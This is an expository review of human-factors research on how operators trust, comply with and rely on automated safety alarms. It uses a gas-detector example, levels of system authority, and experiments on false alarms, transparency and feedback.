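# Operator trust in automated safety alerts and interventions, and how a system's authority affects it

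## What trust, dependence and authority mean

Automated safety systems watch a process for signs of danger. Some warn the operator, the person responsible for that process, some tell the operator what to do, and some act by themselves. Research on operator trust is part of human factors, the study of how people work with machines. It examines why operators such as pilots, nurses, drivers and control-room staff accept, ignore or override these systems. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, trace the idea to the engineer Thomas Sheridan, who argued in the 1970s and 1980s that trust might affect how people deal with automation much as it affects how they deal with each other.

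### One detector at three levels

A gas leak in the compressor hall of a chemical plant might take two minutes to reach a concentration that could ignite. In the simplest setup, a detector sounds a horn in the control room, and the operator has to work out whether there is gas, where it is coming from and what to do. If closing the supply valve takes twenty seconds, she would have a hundred seconds to decide, and she could use them to check a second sensor, look at a camera or call someone on the floor.

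In a second version the screen reads "Close valve 4". The designers have already chosen the remedy, so the operator only has to decide whether to follow it. She still has her hundred seconds in principle, but an instruction encourages an immediate response, and questioning it means checking the remedy as well as the diagnosis. In a third version the equipment closes the valve itself, three seconds after the reading crosses a limit. She has those three seconds to prevent a needless shutdown, and after that she can only reverse it.

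A false alarm is an alert when no gas is present, and a miss is a failure to alert to gas that is there. Operators also complain of nuisance alerts, which are correct by the system's rules but which they consider unnecessary, such as an alert set off by solvent vapour from a cleaning job they authorised an hour ago. The positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are true. A false alarm from the horn takes a minute of the operator's attention, while the same error in the third version stops the plant.

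### Trust is an attitude, dependence is behaviour

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help someone achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and that person is vulnerable. The definition does not apply when nothing is at stake or when the operator does not depend on the machine for anything she wants.

Lee and See call trust an attitude, whereas the most widely cited definition at the time, by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, makes it a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, which is closer to an intention. Lee and See drew on a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions become behaviour if circumstances allow. The gas operator may believe that the horn is usually right, feel confident in it and intend to respond, but still fail to respond because she is handling another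 emergency. If trust were defined as the response itself, that failure would count as distrust.

The behaviour at the end of the chain needs its own name, and dependence is the usual one. It has two parts, which Drnec, Marathe and colleagues (2016), in *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience*, set out. Compliance is acting as an alert asks when it sounds. Reliance is taking the system's silence as a sign that all is well. They can move separately: an operator whom false alarms have worn down may stop answering the horn, yet go on assuming that a quiet control room means a safe one. (Many authors, Lee and See among them, use "reliance" loosely for any use of automation. Here it keeps the narrow sense.)

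Calibration is the match between trust and what the system can do in the situation at hand. Trust that exceeds the system's capability is overtrust, and trust that falls short of it is distrust. Lee and See also describe the resolution and specificity of trust. Resolution is how finely trust tracks differences in capability. An operator with poor resolution trusts a detector that is right half the time about as much as one that is nearly always right. Specificity is whether trust attaches to particular functions and moments or to the machine as a whole. A well-calibrated operator would trust a gas detector to detect methane but doubt it on days when cleaners are working.

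Poor calibration tends to show up as what Parasuraman and Riley (1997) named misuse or disuse. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which leads to lapses in monitoring and skewed decisions. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not intervene while a faulty navigation system let the ship drift off course and run aground. Disuse is neglecting or underusing automation, as when operators in some paper mills, also described by Lee and See, rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Parasuraman and Riley identify false alarms as a common cause of disuse, because designers often set the alarm threshold without regard to how rare the dangerous condition is. They also describe abuse, in which designers and managers automate functions without due regard for the effect on human performance and leave the operator with whatever work remains.

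Misuse has two related forms. Automation bias is following a machine's output instead of checking the evidence oneself, as when the operator closes valve 4 without checking the second sensor. Complacency is monitoring an automated system less than its actual reliability warrants. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found that complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention, which suggests it is less of a moral failing than the everyday word implies. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, describe it as a shift of attention towards the manual work, which may be rational when the automation is very reliable. Eye-tracking studies in their review support this account. Operators who missed the automation's failures had looked less at its display, and moving the display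 to the centre of the screen did not solve the problem.

It is still unclear when an operator should be called complacent. Some researchers infer complacency solely from a missed failure, but Merritt and colleagues point out that this comes close to defining the cause by its effect. The alternative, comparing the operator's rate of checking with an optimal rate, is sounder in principle, but the optimal rate is hard to work out outside the laboratory.

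### Stages of automation and levels of authority

The three versions of the gas detector differ in how much of the work the machine does. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides that work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying out the action. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. The horn automates only the first two stages. The instruction on the screen adds the third, and the self-closing valve adds the fourth.

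The model's levels within each stage draw on a ten-step scale of automation in decision-making that Sheridan had devised with William Verplank. At step 1 the computer offers no help. At step 4 it suggests one course of action, at step 5 it carries out the suggestion if the human approves, and at step 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto. At step 10 it decides everything and ignores the human. Parasuraman and colleagues built the model to help designers choose what to automate and how far, on the premise that automation changes human work as well as replacing it.

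Researchers dispute how well the model describes real workplaces. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to a paper by David Kaber, agree with him that models of this type may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that research should move from constrained artificial tasks towards real operating environments. The stages are still useful for describing what a system does, but less useful for predicting how an operator will respond.

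The stages and levels together give the degree of automation, which is how much of the sensing, judging, deciding and acting the machine does. Authority is separate, and covers what a system may do without the operator's consent and whose command prevails when the two conflict. A planning system that diagnoses a leak, works out a complete shutdown sequence and then waits for a keypress is highly automated but has little authority. A spring-loaded relief valve has more authority, even though it does almost no analysis, because it opens without the operator's consent. Five steps of authority are enough to distinguish most real systems.

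| Authority level | What the gas system does | What the operator has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Informs | Sounds a horn | Whether there is gas, and what to do about it |
| Instructs | Displays "Close valve 4" | Whether to carry out the instruction |
| Acts after consent | Prepares the shutdown and waits for a keypress | Whether to approve |
| Acts unless overridden | Closes the valve, which the operator can stop or reverse | Whether to intervene, within seconds or afterwards |
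| Acts with the final say | Closes the valve and blocks any command to reopen it while the reading is high | Nothing at that moment; beforehand, whether to run the plant with the system on |

The ladder combines the question of whether the system may start an action unasked with the question of who has the final say. The fourth and fifth rows have the same answer to the first question but opposite answers to the second. A system can also have the final say without being able to start an action. For example, an interlock might never close a valve itself but still prevent the operator from opening one while gas is present.

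An override (any operator action that rejects, stops or reverses what the system advises or does) has to be usable in the time available. If a valve closes in three seconds and the stop button takes five to reach, the system has final authority over that closure, even if the operator can stop it according to the manual. *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation*, a thesis from North Carolina State University, treats the authority to switch automation on as a distinct kind, which can rest with the human, the computer, or both through mutual suggestion and approval.

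### Where trust comes from and how researchers measure it

Two operators can trust the same detector differently, and one operator's trust can change between a quiet shift and a busy one. Hoff and Bashir (2015) sorted these variations into three layers after reviewing 127 experiments in 101 papers published between 2002 and mid-2013. Dispositional trust is a person's lasting tendency to trust machines in general. Merritt and colleagues measured it with questionnaire items such as "I usually trust machines until there is a reason not to". Situational trust depends on the circumstances, including workload, risk and the operator's confidence in their own skill. Learned trust comes from experience of the particular system and from its reputation. Designers can affect learned trust most directly, because it changes with each false alarm and each correct alert.

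Researchers measure trust mainly by asking people about it or by watching what they do. (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, add a third family, physiological signals, but these are hard to tell apart from plain stress.) A study of airport baggage screeners, *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, used both main methods. Its participants filled in a twelve-item questionnaire, rating statements such as "The system is reliable" on a seven-point scale. The behavioural measures were two fractions:

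- compliance = bags that the screener rejected when the aid indicated a target ÷ all bags for which the aid indicated a target
- reliance = bags that the screener passed when the aid indicated no target ÷ all bags for which the aid indicated no target

If the aid flags 40 bags and the screener rejects 30 of them, compliance is 75 per cent. Neither fraction shows whether the screener was right to agree. A screener who always copies the aid scores 100 per cent on both, and so does one who checks every bag carefully and agrees with an aid that is always right. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, make this objection to much of the research on advice from AI systems. They think the important question is whether people can tell correct advice from incorrect advice in each case and act on the difference. They found 22 studies that measured this objectively, but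 20 of those used novices, so there is little evidence of this kind so far about trained operators.

The trust people report on questionnaires often does not match how much they depend on automation. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed the published correlations between the two and found them quite low on average. In experiments that varied the automation's reliability, trust ratings rose with reliability about twice as fast as dependence did. A hospital or airline that surveys its staff after an upgrade could therefore easily overestimate how much their behaviour has changed.

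*The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025), a US Army experiment, found the same gap among professionals. Seventeen military aviators used a simulator that offered automation on four simultaneous tasks, with reliability set at 70 or 90 per cent. Their general propensity to trust technology predicted the trust they reported after each trial, but neither score predicted how much they used the automation. Workload and the type of task did predict use. Aviators were more likely to accept the system's prompts when they felt busier, and they chose to hand over tracking and resource management more often than the other tasks. With only 17 participants, the study could have missed a moderate effect of trust, so its null result is weak evidence alone but stronger alongside Patton and Wickens's review.

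Studies disagree on how closely self-reported trust matches behaviour. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (2024) cites work in which the two agreed closely, and other work in which they diverged so far that one team coined the phrase "trust reliance paradox". Some divergence is to be expected if trust is only one of several influences on behaviour. Lee and See note that an operator may trust a system but lack the time to engage it, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Drnec and colleagues collect cases of people who reported high trust but chose manual control, and of others who reported low trust but relied on a poor system because they were overloaded. Workplace rules can also cause divergence, since an operator required to obey an instruction will comply whether or not she trusts it. When a system has the highest level of authority,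 the operator has no chance to refuse, so there is hardly any behaviour to measure.

### Why trust matters more as autonomy grows

An operator who receives only warnings needs very little trust, because she can check each one before acting on it. Each increase in the system's authority removes some of that checking. When a system acts by itself, the operator reviews only a sample of its decisions, after the event, and often from a summary instead of the raw readings. For the decisions she does not review, she can rely only on trust. Lee and See make the general point that trust replaces supervision when direct observation becomes impractical.

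The operator's understanding of the situation also weakens. The FAA's *Automation*, a chapter of design guidance from the US aviation regulator, warns that users cannot stay aware of a system's state passively, and that being less actively involved may slow their responses in an emergency and, over time, cause them to lose skill. The operator of a highly autonomous system therefore has fewer chances to judge it and may be less able to when one comes, so she is slower to discover if her trust is badly calibrated.

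At the highest level of authority, however, the system has the final say, so the operator's trust cannot change what happens in the moment. Her trust still affects whether she leaves the system on, whether a maintenance crew bypasses it, and how close to the limit she is willing to run the plant because she expects the system to intervene.

### Rule-based and learned systems

Much of the field evidence comes from systems that follow rules written by engineers, such as aircraft collision warnings, ground avoidance in fighter jets and flight-control protections. Sepsis alerts can be either rule-based or machine-learned. In *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2024) distinguish automation, which performs repetitive tasks by static rules, from AI, which handles uncertainty and novel situations. They note that it can be hard to understand how current AI reaches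 a result.

Operators can learn more about a fixed-rule system than about one that learned from data, which makes it easier to calibrate their trust. Lee and See list three kinds of information that support trust: the system's purpose, the process by which it works, and its past performance. A gas detector with a fixed limit offers all three. An operator can read the limit in the manual, predict which cleaning jobs will set the detector off, and discount those alerts while still trusting the rest. A detector that learned its criteria from data offers much less information about process, so she has to base her trust mainly on its past performance. This is a less reliable guide than it looks, because a learned detector can do worse on cases unlike its training data, and a retrained version may make different mistakes from the one she got used to. Findings about how operators respond to false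 alarms, time pressure and loss of control probably apply to learned systems too, since they concern human behavior. It is much less certain that operators will come to know a learned system's limits as well as pilots have come to know those of their rule-based warnings.

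## Experiments on alarms: when people respond and what changes their response

Most safety alarms are false, even when the detector is good, because the dangers they warn of are rare. Suppose 10 of a gas detector's 1,000 readings come from real leaks. If the detector catches 90 per cent of the leaks and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the harmless readings, it will raise 9 true alarms and about 50 false ones.

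| | Leak | No leak | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 9 | 49.5 | 58.5 |
| Silence | 1 | 940.5 | 941.5 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The detector sounds 58.5 times on average, and 9 of those alarms are true, so its positive predictive value is 9 ÷ 58.5, or about 15 per cent. Yet it classifies 949.5 of the 1,000 readings correctly, so its manufacturer could truthfully advertise it as 95 per cent accurate. Most of its alarms are false because 5 per cent of the 990 harmless readings is far more than 90 per cent of the other 10.

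Designers add to the imbalance on purpose. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, describe a "fail-safe approach" in almost all safety-related workplaces, where designers set alarm thresholds very low to miss as few critical events as possible. Signal detection theory distinguishes a detector's sensitivity, written d′, which is how well it tells danger from harmless noise, from its criterion, which is how much evidence it needs before it sounds. Only better sensitivity reduces both misses and false alarms at once. With a stricter criterion and about the same sensitivity as before, the gas detector might catch 70 per cent of leaks and flag 1 per cent of harmless readings. It would then give 7 true alarms and 9.9 false ones, a positive predictive value of 41 per cent, but it would miss three leaks instead of one.

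Laboratory experiments mostly avoid this problem by making danger common. In Wiczorek and Meyer's experiment, half of the items were faulty, and 90 per cent of the items flagged by the better of the two automated aids were actually faulty. If only 1 per cent of the items had been faulty, about 8 per cent of the same aid's flags would have been correct. Participants in such experiments therefore see alarms that are far more likely to be correct than many real ones.

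### When it pays to respond

An operator who cannot check an alarm has to weigh the risk of responding needlessly against the risk of missing a real danger. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, C_false the loss from responding to a false alarm, and C_miss the loss from failing to respond to a real danger.

- average cost of responding = (1 − p) × C_false
- average cost of not responding = p × C_miss

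Responding to an alarm leads to a smaller expected loss than ignoring it when p × C_miss exceeds (1 − p) × C_false, or equivalently when p is greater than C_false ÷ (C_false + C_miss). Here p is the probability that the alarm is true, C_miss is the loss from ignoring a true alarm, and C_false is the loss from responding to a false one.

After an alarm from the gas detector, p is 9 ÷ 58.5, so responding is worthwhile if a miss costs more than 5.5 times (49.5 ÷ 9) as much as a needless response. If closing the valve needlessly costs £10,000 in lost production, the operator should close it whenever a real leak would do more than £55,000 of damage. An explosion would cost far more than that, so she should respond to every alarm, even though 85 per cent are false. When the detector is silent, p is only 1 in 941.5, and closing the valve as a precaution would be worthwhile only if a miss cost more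 than 940 times as much as a needless closure.

Checking first is often better than either. If a check would settle the matter in time, it is worth making as long as it costs less than both of the averages above. With a £10,000 closure that means up to about £8,500. Partial evidence helps too. If a second detector of the same quality sounds, and its errors are independent of the first one's, the chance of a real leak rises from 15 to about 77 per cent. (Real detectors often share causes of error, such as solvent vapour, in which case the second alarm adds much less.)

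The rule assumes that the operator knows p and how much harm an interruption and a miss would each do, but she rarely knows these. She also bears each interruption herself, while the harm from a miss may fall mostly on others. When a detector acts by itself, its designers have in effect already applied the rule by choosing its threshold.

### False alarms, misses and attention

Joachim Meyer's papers of 2001 and 2004 introduced the distinction between compliance and reliance into this research. The response rule implies that an operator's compliance should depend only on how often alarms are true, and reliance only on how often silence is safe. False alarms should reduce compliance without affecting reliance, and misses should do the reverse. Several experiments have tested whether people's compliance and reliance change independently in this way.

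Stephen Dixon and Christopher Wickens had pilots fly a simulated drone, search for ground targets and monitor four gauges with the help of an auditory alert. More misses reduced only reliance, but more false alarms appeared to reduce both compliance and reliance. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues then tracked pilots' eyes in a similar task, using aids that were 60 per cent reliable and prone to either misses or false alarms. Frequent false alarms drew the pilots' gaze towards the gauges and away from their other work, as one would expect misses to do. Both experiments were too small to settle the matter, and pilots typically met only two or three errors of a given type.

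*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) reports a stronger test. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a drifting ball on target while they watched a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. The gauge left its safe range in half of the 80 trials, and the students had to press a key when it did. One group had no aid and another had a perfect one. The other two groups had aids that were right in 60 per cent of trials. One aid gave 32 false alarms and no misses, and the other gave 32 misses and no false alarms. The experimenters told the students in advance which type of error to expect.

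Students who relied on the aid could ignore the gauge and concentrate on tracking the ball, so lower tracking error in the seconds before any alert or failure suggested more reliance. Average error was 98 with a perfect aid, 131 with no aid, 182 in the miss group and 243 in the false-alarm group. The difference between the miss and false-alarm groups was not statistically significant. But the false-alarm group tracked clearly worse than the perfect-aid group even in trials where the aid stayed silent, although its silence was never wrong. The false-alarm group was also worse at detecting failures, with a d′ of 2.04, compared with 2.61 for the miss group and 3.03 for students working without an aid.

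Students with the miss-prone aid responded to every true alert, so the misses did not reduce their compliance. They also found 95 per cent of the failures that the aid missed, so the main drawback of the misses was the attention students needed to find those failures.

The false-alarm group may have tracked poorly for a more ordinary reason. Their aid sounded in 72 of 80 trials, so a student could expect an alert within seconds nearly every time. It would be sensible to prepare by watching the gauge, whether or not she trusted the aid when it was silent. Operators in a control room where the alarm sounds twice a shift would not have that reason to keep watching, so false alarms might reduce their reliance less than they did here.

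Later evidence gives more support to Meyer's original idea. Schuler's doctoral dissertation, *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (2024), pooled published experiments and counted how often people followed an aid without checking. Compliance rose with the share of alarms that were true (a regression coefficient of 0.74), and reliance rose with the share of silences that were safe (0.89). People checked more when the aid performed worse. In Schuler's own experiments, which also paired detection with a tracking task, participants adapted separately to false alarms and misses, and they gave up some detection accuracy to attend to the tracking.

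The two sets of results are compatible if false alarms disturb attention more widely than they disturb decisions. In Dixon and colleagues' false-alarm group, students agreed with the aid's correct silence 92 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent for the perfect aid. By that measure their reliance hardly changed, and only their tracking got worse. A hospital or plant that audits only responses to alarms could therefore miss much of the harm false alarms do.

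### The cry-wolf effect

After repeated false alarms, operators may respond more slowly or stop responding to some or all of the alarms, as hospital staff sometimes do with automated alerts about their patients. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect, from the title of a book by Shlomo Breznitz.

If a miss does only three times as much harm as a needless response, the operator of the gas detector should ignore its alarms, even if its designers urge her to respond. The effect becomes dangerous when operators discount alarms that they should answer under the response rule. One way they do this is probability matching, which James Bliss and colleagues studied in 1995. People who do it answer roughly the same share of alarms as they believe to be true. This is usually worse than following the better of two consistent policies, answering every alarm or answering none. Suppose a needless response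 does one unit of harm and a miss does 20. Over the 1,000 readings, answering every alarm from the gas detector results in 69.5 units of harm, and ignoring them all results in 200. Answering 15 per cent of them at random results in about 180, because the operator would catch only one or two of the ten leaks.

However, operators seldom choose at random which alarms to answer if they can see any evidence for themselves. The students in Dixon and colleagues' false-alarm group responded to 93 per cent of the true alerts but only 35 per cent of the false ones, and they could tell the two apart only by reading the gauge. The cry-wolf effect is probably most harmful where operators cannot see the underlying evidence or have no time to look, because they can then only discount true and false alarms alike.

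### How reliable an aid needs to be

Wickens and Dixon reviewed the experiments on imperfect aids in 2007 and estimated that an aid stops helping when its reliability falls below about 70 per cent. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, cite a threshold of 70 to 75 per cent, below which people may do worse with the aid than without it. They add that people often keep using a poor aid to save effort for other tasks. Regulators could use a single figure like this, and the Federal Aviation Administration surveyed the same kind of experiments to find out whether a valid accuracy criterion exists for a tool that predicts conflicts between aircraft.

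The estimate does not transfer easily to rare dangers. Reliability here means the share of all the aid's judgements that are correct, so the gas detector scores 95 per cent although most of its alarms are false. A detector with a dead battery would score 99 per cent, because silence is correct for 990 of the 1,000 readings. Reliability also combines false alarms and misses, and Dixon and colleagues' two aids were both 60 per cent reliable but had different effects on detection. For alarms about rare dangers, the positive predictive value and the number of missed events are more informative than overall reliability.

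Whether an aid helps also depends on how good the operator is without it. An aid that is right 80 per cent of the time could help someone who is right 65 per cent of the time but hinder someone who is right 90 per cent of the time. Even a good aid may not speed people up. In Zhang and colleagues' first experiment, 36 students sorted shapes into near-circles and ellipses with an aid that was 82 per cent reliable, one that was 50 per cent reliable, or no aid. They were slower with the 50 per cent aid than on their own, and no faster with the 82 per cent aid, although valid advice helped somewhat with the difficult shapes.

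### Trust against self-confidence

Operators who can judge the evidence themselves must choose between the aid's advice and their own judgement. John Lee and Neville Moray, who studied people running a simulated pasteurisation plant in the early 1990s, proposed that operators use automation when their trust in it exceeds their confidence in themselves, and work by hand when their self-confidence is higher. Zhang and colleagues cite two studies in support. In one, people tended to disregard automated advice when their self-confidence exceeded their trust, particularly in familiar settings. In the other, the gap between trust and self-confidence strongly predicted whether people chose manual or automatic control, and people were also generally biased towards their own abilities.

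If this account is right, operators underuse good aids because they overrate themselves or underrate the aid, and feedback on their performance should correct the error. Wiczorek and Meyer tested this with 80 students at Tel Aviv University. The students judged from pictures of vertical bars whether products were intact or faulty, first alone and then with an aid that displayed "Pass" or "Sort out" under each picture. Half of them had an aid that was more accurate than they were (right 90 per cent of the time), and half had one that was less accurate (70 per cent). Within each half, one group learned after every decision whether it had been correct, while the other had received such feedback only during training.

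The results, as d′, were as follows. (A d′ of 0 is guesswork. For an unbiased judge in this task, 1.05 corresponds to 70 per cent correct and 2.6 to 90 per cent.)

| | Aid alone | Students alone | Together, no feedback | Together, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better aid | 2.6 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Poorer aid | 1.05 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

Without feedback, students with the better aid did not benefit significantly from it, though they would have done much better by copying it every time. Their ratings fit Lee and Moray's account up to this point. They had rated their confidence in their own decisions at 3.5 out of 5 and their trust in the aid at 3.4, as if the two were equally good. Feedback made them follow the aid more, and their performance rose nearly to the aid's level.

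Students trusted the poorer aid less than they trusted themselves (2.5 against 3.5), so on Lee and Moray's account they should have ignored it. They still followed it some of the time and did worse than they had alone, and feedback did not stop them from following it. Across the whole experiment, early trust predicted reliance (a correlation of 0.31) but not compliance, while self-confidence predicted neither. Feedback did not work by changing the ratings in the expected way. It left trust unchanged according to the analysis of the ratings, although the paper's abstract reports an increase, and it raised self-confidence instead of reducing it. The rise in self-confidence is hard to interpret, because students who had just worked with an aid may have been rating the pair's performance as much as their own.

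Wiczorek and Meyer think the students treated the task as teamwork with no clear division of responsibility. Someone who believes that both partners should contribute will rely too much on a poor aid and too little on a good one. They point to similar behaviour between people. In one study of advice, experts accepted about 20 per cent of novices' suggestions, and even novices accepted no more than 40 per cent of the advice they received. If this is the cause, the remedy is to assign the task to whichever partner is better at it, unless the two use different evidence and can correct each other.

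Lee and Moray's account may still hold for the kind of decision they studied. Their operators had to choose between automatic and manual control, whereas a student looking at a bar and a coloured cue could combine the information from both without choosing between them. An operator responding to an alarm is usually more like the student.

### Telling operators about the aid's errors

If operators misjudge an alarm because they do not know how often it is wrong, the simplest remedy is to tell them. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021) tested this in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, using a task based on naval mine hunting. Seventy people with no experience of the work searched sonar images of the seabed, half of which contained a digitally inserted mine. In some blocks of trials, an aid drew a rectangle around anything it classified as a mine. The aid was always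 right in 83 per cent of trials, but the researchers varied the balance of its errors. On the low setting, it raised false alarms on 12 per cent of the empty images and missed 22 per cent of the mines. On the high setting, it raised false alarms on 24 per cent and missed 10 per cent. The researchers told only one of the two groups the false-alarm rate before each block.

Participants who knew the aid's false-alarm rate trusted it more, though the difference only just reached statistical significance. The aid also influenced their responses less. When it was on its high setting, the uninformed group became more willing to report a mine, although mines were no more common, while the informed group's willingness hardly changed. But knowing the rate did not help participants find more mines or distinguish them better from rocks. The false-alarm rate had no effect on trust in either group, although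 the researchers had expected one. This could mean that trust was well calibrated, since the aid was equally accurate on both settings, or that novices without feedback could not notice the extra false alarms.

The aid did not help the participants much. After some practice they were right in 84 per cent of trials without it, compared with 81 and 82 per cent with it, and on the high setting they were significantly worse at distinguishing mines than without it. This is a clear exception to the 70 per cent estimate, because the aid was right 83 per cent of the time but gave no advantage to people who could already match it.

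The false-alarm rate may also be the wrong number to disclose. On the high setting, 79 per cent of the aid's alarms were true, because half of the images contained mines. On a real stretch of seabed where one image in a hundred contains a mine, fewer than 4 per cent of alarms would be true at the same setting. An operator who is told only the 24 per cent false-alarm rate cannot work out how likely an alarm is to be true unless she also knows how common mines are. Knocton and colleagues suggest that future experiments try disclosing the positive predictive value, which is the share of alarms that are true. Schuler gave participants likelihood information of this kind and found that they adjusted their behaviour slightly faster than participants who had to learn from experience.

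An aid can also state a probability for each case. Spain and Bliss (2009), in *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, showed 41 students a simulated radar image for one second, followed by accurate advice that a target was 25, 50 or 75 per cent likely. With clear images, students took the percentage into account, reporting a target in about 8 of 24 trials at 25 per cent, 13 at 50 per cent and 18 at 75 per cent. They also made more false alarms as the stated probability rose. At the highest level, they reported a target in 63 per cent of the target-free images, compared with 36 per cent when they had no advice. Spain and Bliss treat this as a form of automation bias, but some of the increase follows from the response rule, since someone who believes that a target is 75 per cent likely should accept weaker evidence for it.

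The researchers also described the aid to some students as an advanced system with superior test scores and to others as an obsolete one. When the images were poor and the stated confidence was 50 or 75 per cent, students followed the aid more often if they had been told it was advanced, although only the description differed. Operators may respond to a system's reputation when they cannot see enough to judge its advice.

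### Transparency, feedback and self-assessment

More detailed explanations may also help, because they let the operator check the reasoning behind each piece of advice. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, asked 193 participants to choose between two drones for each of 120 missions. An aid recommended one, and it was reliable in either 65 or 90 per cent of missions. All participants saw the aid's scores for travel time, fuel use and how easily an enemy could discover the drone. Those in the high-transparency groups also saw how it had calculated the scores and which hazards, such as thunderstorms, it had included, so they could spot any it had left out. An acceptance counted as correct only if they accepted good advice and also recognised whether the information behind it was accurate.

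High transparency raised correct acceptances from 88 to 94 per cent and cut the time for correct decisions from 18.0 to 13.5 seconds. Participants also reported a slightly lower workload. The main benefit was for the unreliable aid. With less transparency, participants used its good advice less well than the reliable aid's, and high transparency removed that gap. Participants trusted the reliable aid more than the unreliable one (3.1 against 2.3 out of 5), and high transparency did not change either rating.

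Transparency did not prevent misuse, however. When the reliable aid recommended the wrong drone, participants rejected its advice 65 per cent of the time with the fuller display and 67 per cent with the simpler one. With the fuller display and the unreliable aid, they rejected wrong advice 76 per cent of the time. Participants with the reliable aid were probably complacent, even though the fuller display made checking easier. Gegoff and colleagues could not confirm this because they did not record where participants looked. The experiment also had no group working without an aid, so it cannot show whether the advice was better than none.

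Feedback improved behaviour in Wiczorek and Meyer's experiment, where each aid's accuracy stayed constant. Holland and Neyedli (2025) tested what happens when accuracy changes in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*. In their experiment, 80 people recruited online judged whether an image contained more orange or more blue pixels, when the split was 51 to 49. Participants saw the image, received an aid's recommendation, accepted or rejected it, and then learned the right answer. For half of them, the aid's reliability rose from 50 to 100 per cent over six blocks of 50 trials, and for the rest it fell from 100 to 50. Participants rated their trust and their self-confidence every ten trials.

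Participants' trust did not rise or fall with the aid's reliability. The group that began with a perfect aid trusted it more throughout, even at the end, when its advice was no better than chance. Self-confidence did not change either. Participants' accuracy did rise and fall with the aid's, which suggests that they kept following it as it deteriorated. Holland and Neyedli suggest that feedback stabilised trust, because earlier experiments without feedback had found that trust declined over time. Their experiment cannot establish this, since everyone received feedback. It does show that telling people the right answer 300 times was not enough to make them revise a first impression. Operators could have the same difficulty with a detector whose sensor is ageing, although they may have better reasons than online volunteers to notice.

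With all these remedies, the operator still has to work out when the aid is likely to be wrong. In *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust*, Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues (2025) had the machine do part of that work. Participants worked with a neural network that labelled photographs of animals and vehicles with 80 per cent accuracy. For each of 50 images, the system displayed either a request for help or a message that it needed none, and the participant had five seconds to decide whether to step in. In one version, the requests depended on the probability that the network assigned to its own label, which is a poor guide to whether the label is correct. In the other, they depended on a confidence score from a second network trained to predict the first one's mistakes.

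The versions were equally accurate, so any difference came from how well each one identified its own errors. In the first round, participants reported about 34 per cent more trust in the version with the trained self-assessment. They took over needlessly about 4 times per session instead of 9, and let through about 2 of its errors instead of 5. The combined accuracy of participant and system rose from 90 to 95 per cent. The pattern was the same in a second round, where a learned model triggered the requests for help, and trust increased by 52 per cent. In earlier research, showing participants an image classifier's ordinary probabilities did not increase their trust, which suggests that a confidence score helps only if it is accurate.

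This is the most encouraging result of the group, but it has the weakest sample. Each of the two rounds had eight participants, all engineers and scientists who had experience with AI and worked at HRL Laboratories, where the researchers also work. The task was also unusually favourable to the human partner. Participants had no other work to do, and they could judge each request for help at a glance because anyone can see whether a photograph shows a cat or a ship. A request for help is itself an alarm, and if the machine's errors were as rare as gas leaks, most of its requests would be false alarms. Warmsley and colleagues acknowledge that no known method guarantees that a complex system will assess itself accurately in a novel situation.

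## Experiments on giving the system more authority

An operator who can see the evidence behind an alarm usually rejects more false alarms than true ones, but she can do this only if the system leaves the action to her. The gas detector described earlier raises 9 true alarms and 49.5 false ones in 1,000 readings. If the operator checks each alarm and rejects 90 per cent of the false ones, but also 10 per cent of the true ones by mistake, she closes the valve for about 8 real leaks and about 5 false alarms. If the detector closes the valve by itself, it does so for 9 real leaks and about 50 false alarms.

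On average, the operator's checking misses 0.9 more leaks and prevents 44.55 needless closures. The automatic valve therefore does less harm only if a missed leak costs more than 49.5 times as much as a needless closure (44.55 ÷ 0.9), or £495,000 if a needless closure costs £10,000. An explosion could cost more than that. The break-even point is probably lower, because checking takes up the operator's time and the gas might ignite while she is looking at a camera.

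### Why a detector that acts usually needs a stricter threshold

The designers could prevent many of the needless closures by setting the detector to require stronger evidence before it raises an alarm. At the stricter setting from the earlier example, it catches 7 of the 10 leaks and raises 9.9 false alarms. The table compares the two settings, assuming that the operator filters equally well at both. In the last column, a needless closure counts as 1 unit of harm and a missed leak as 10.

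| | Leaks stopped | Needless closures | Leaks missed | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original setting, detector warns | 8.1 | 5.0 | 1.9 | 24 |
| Stricter setting, detector warns | 6.3 | 1.0 | 3.7 | 38 |
| Original setting, detector acts | 9 | 49.5 | 1 | 60 |
| Stricter setting, detector acts | 7 | 9.9 | 3 | 40 |

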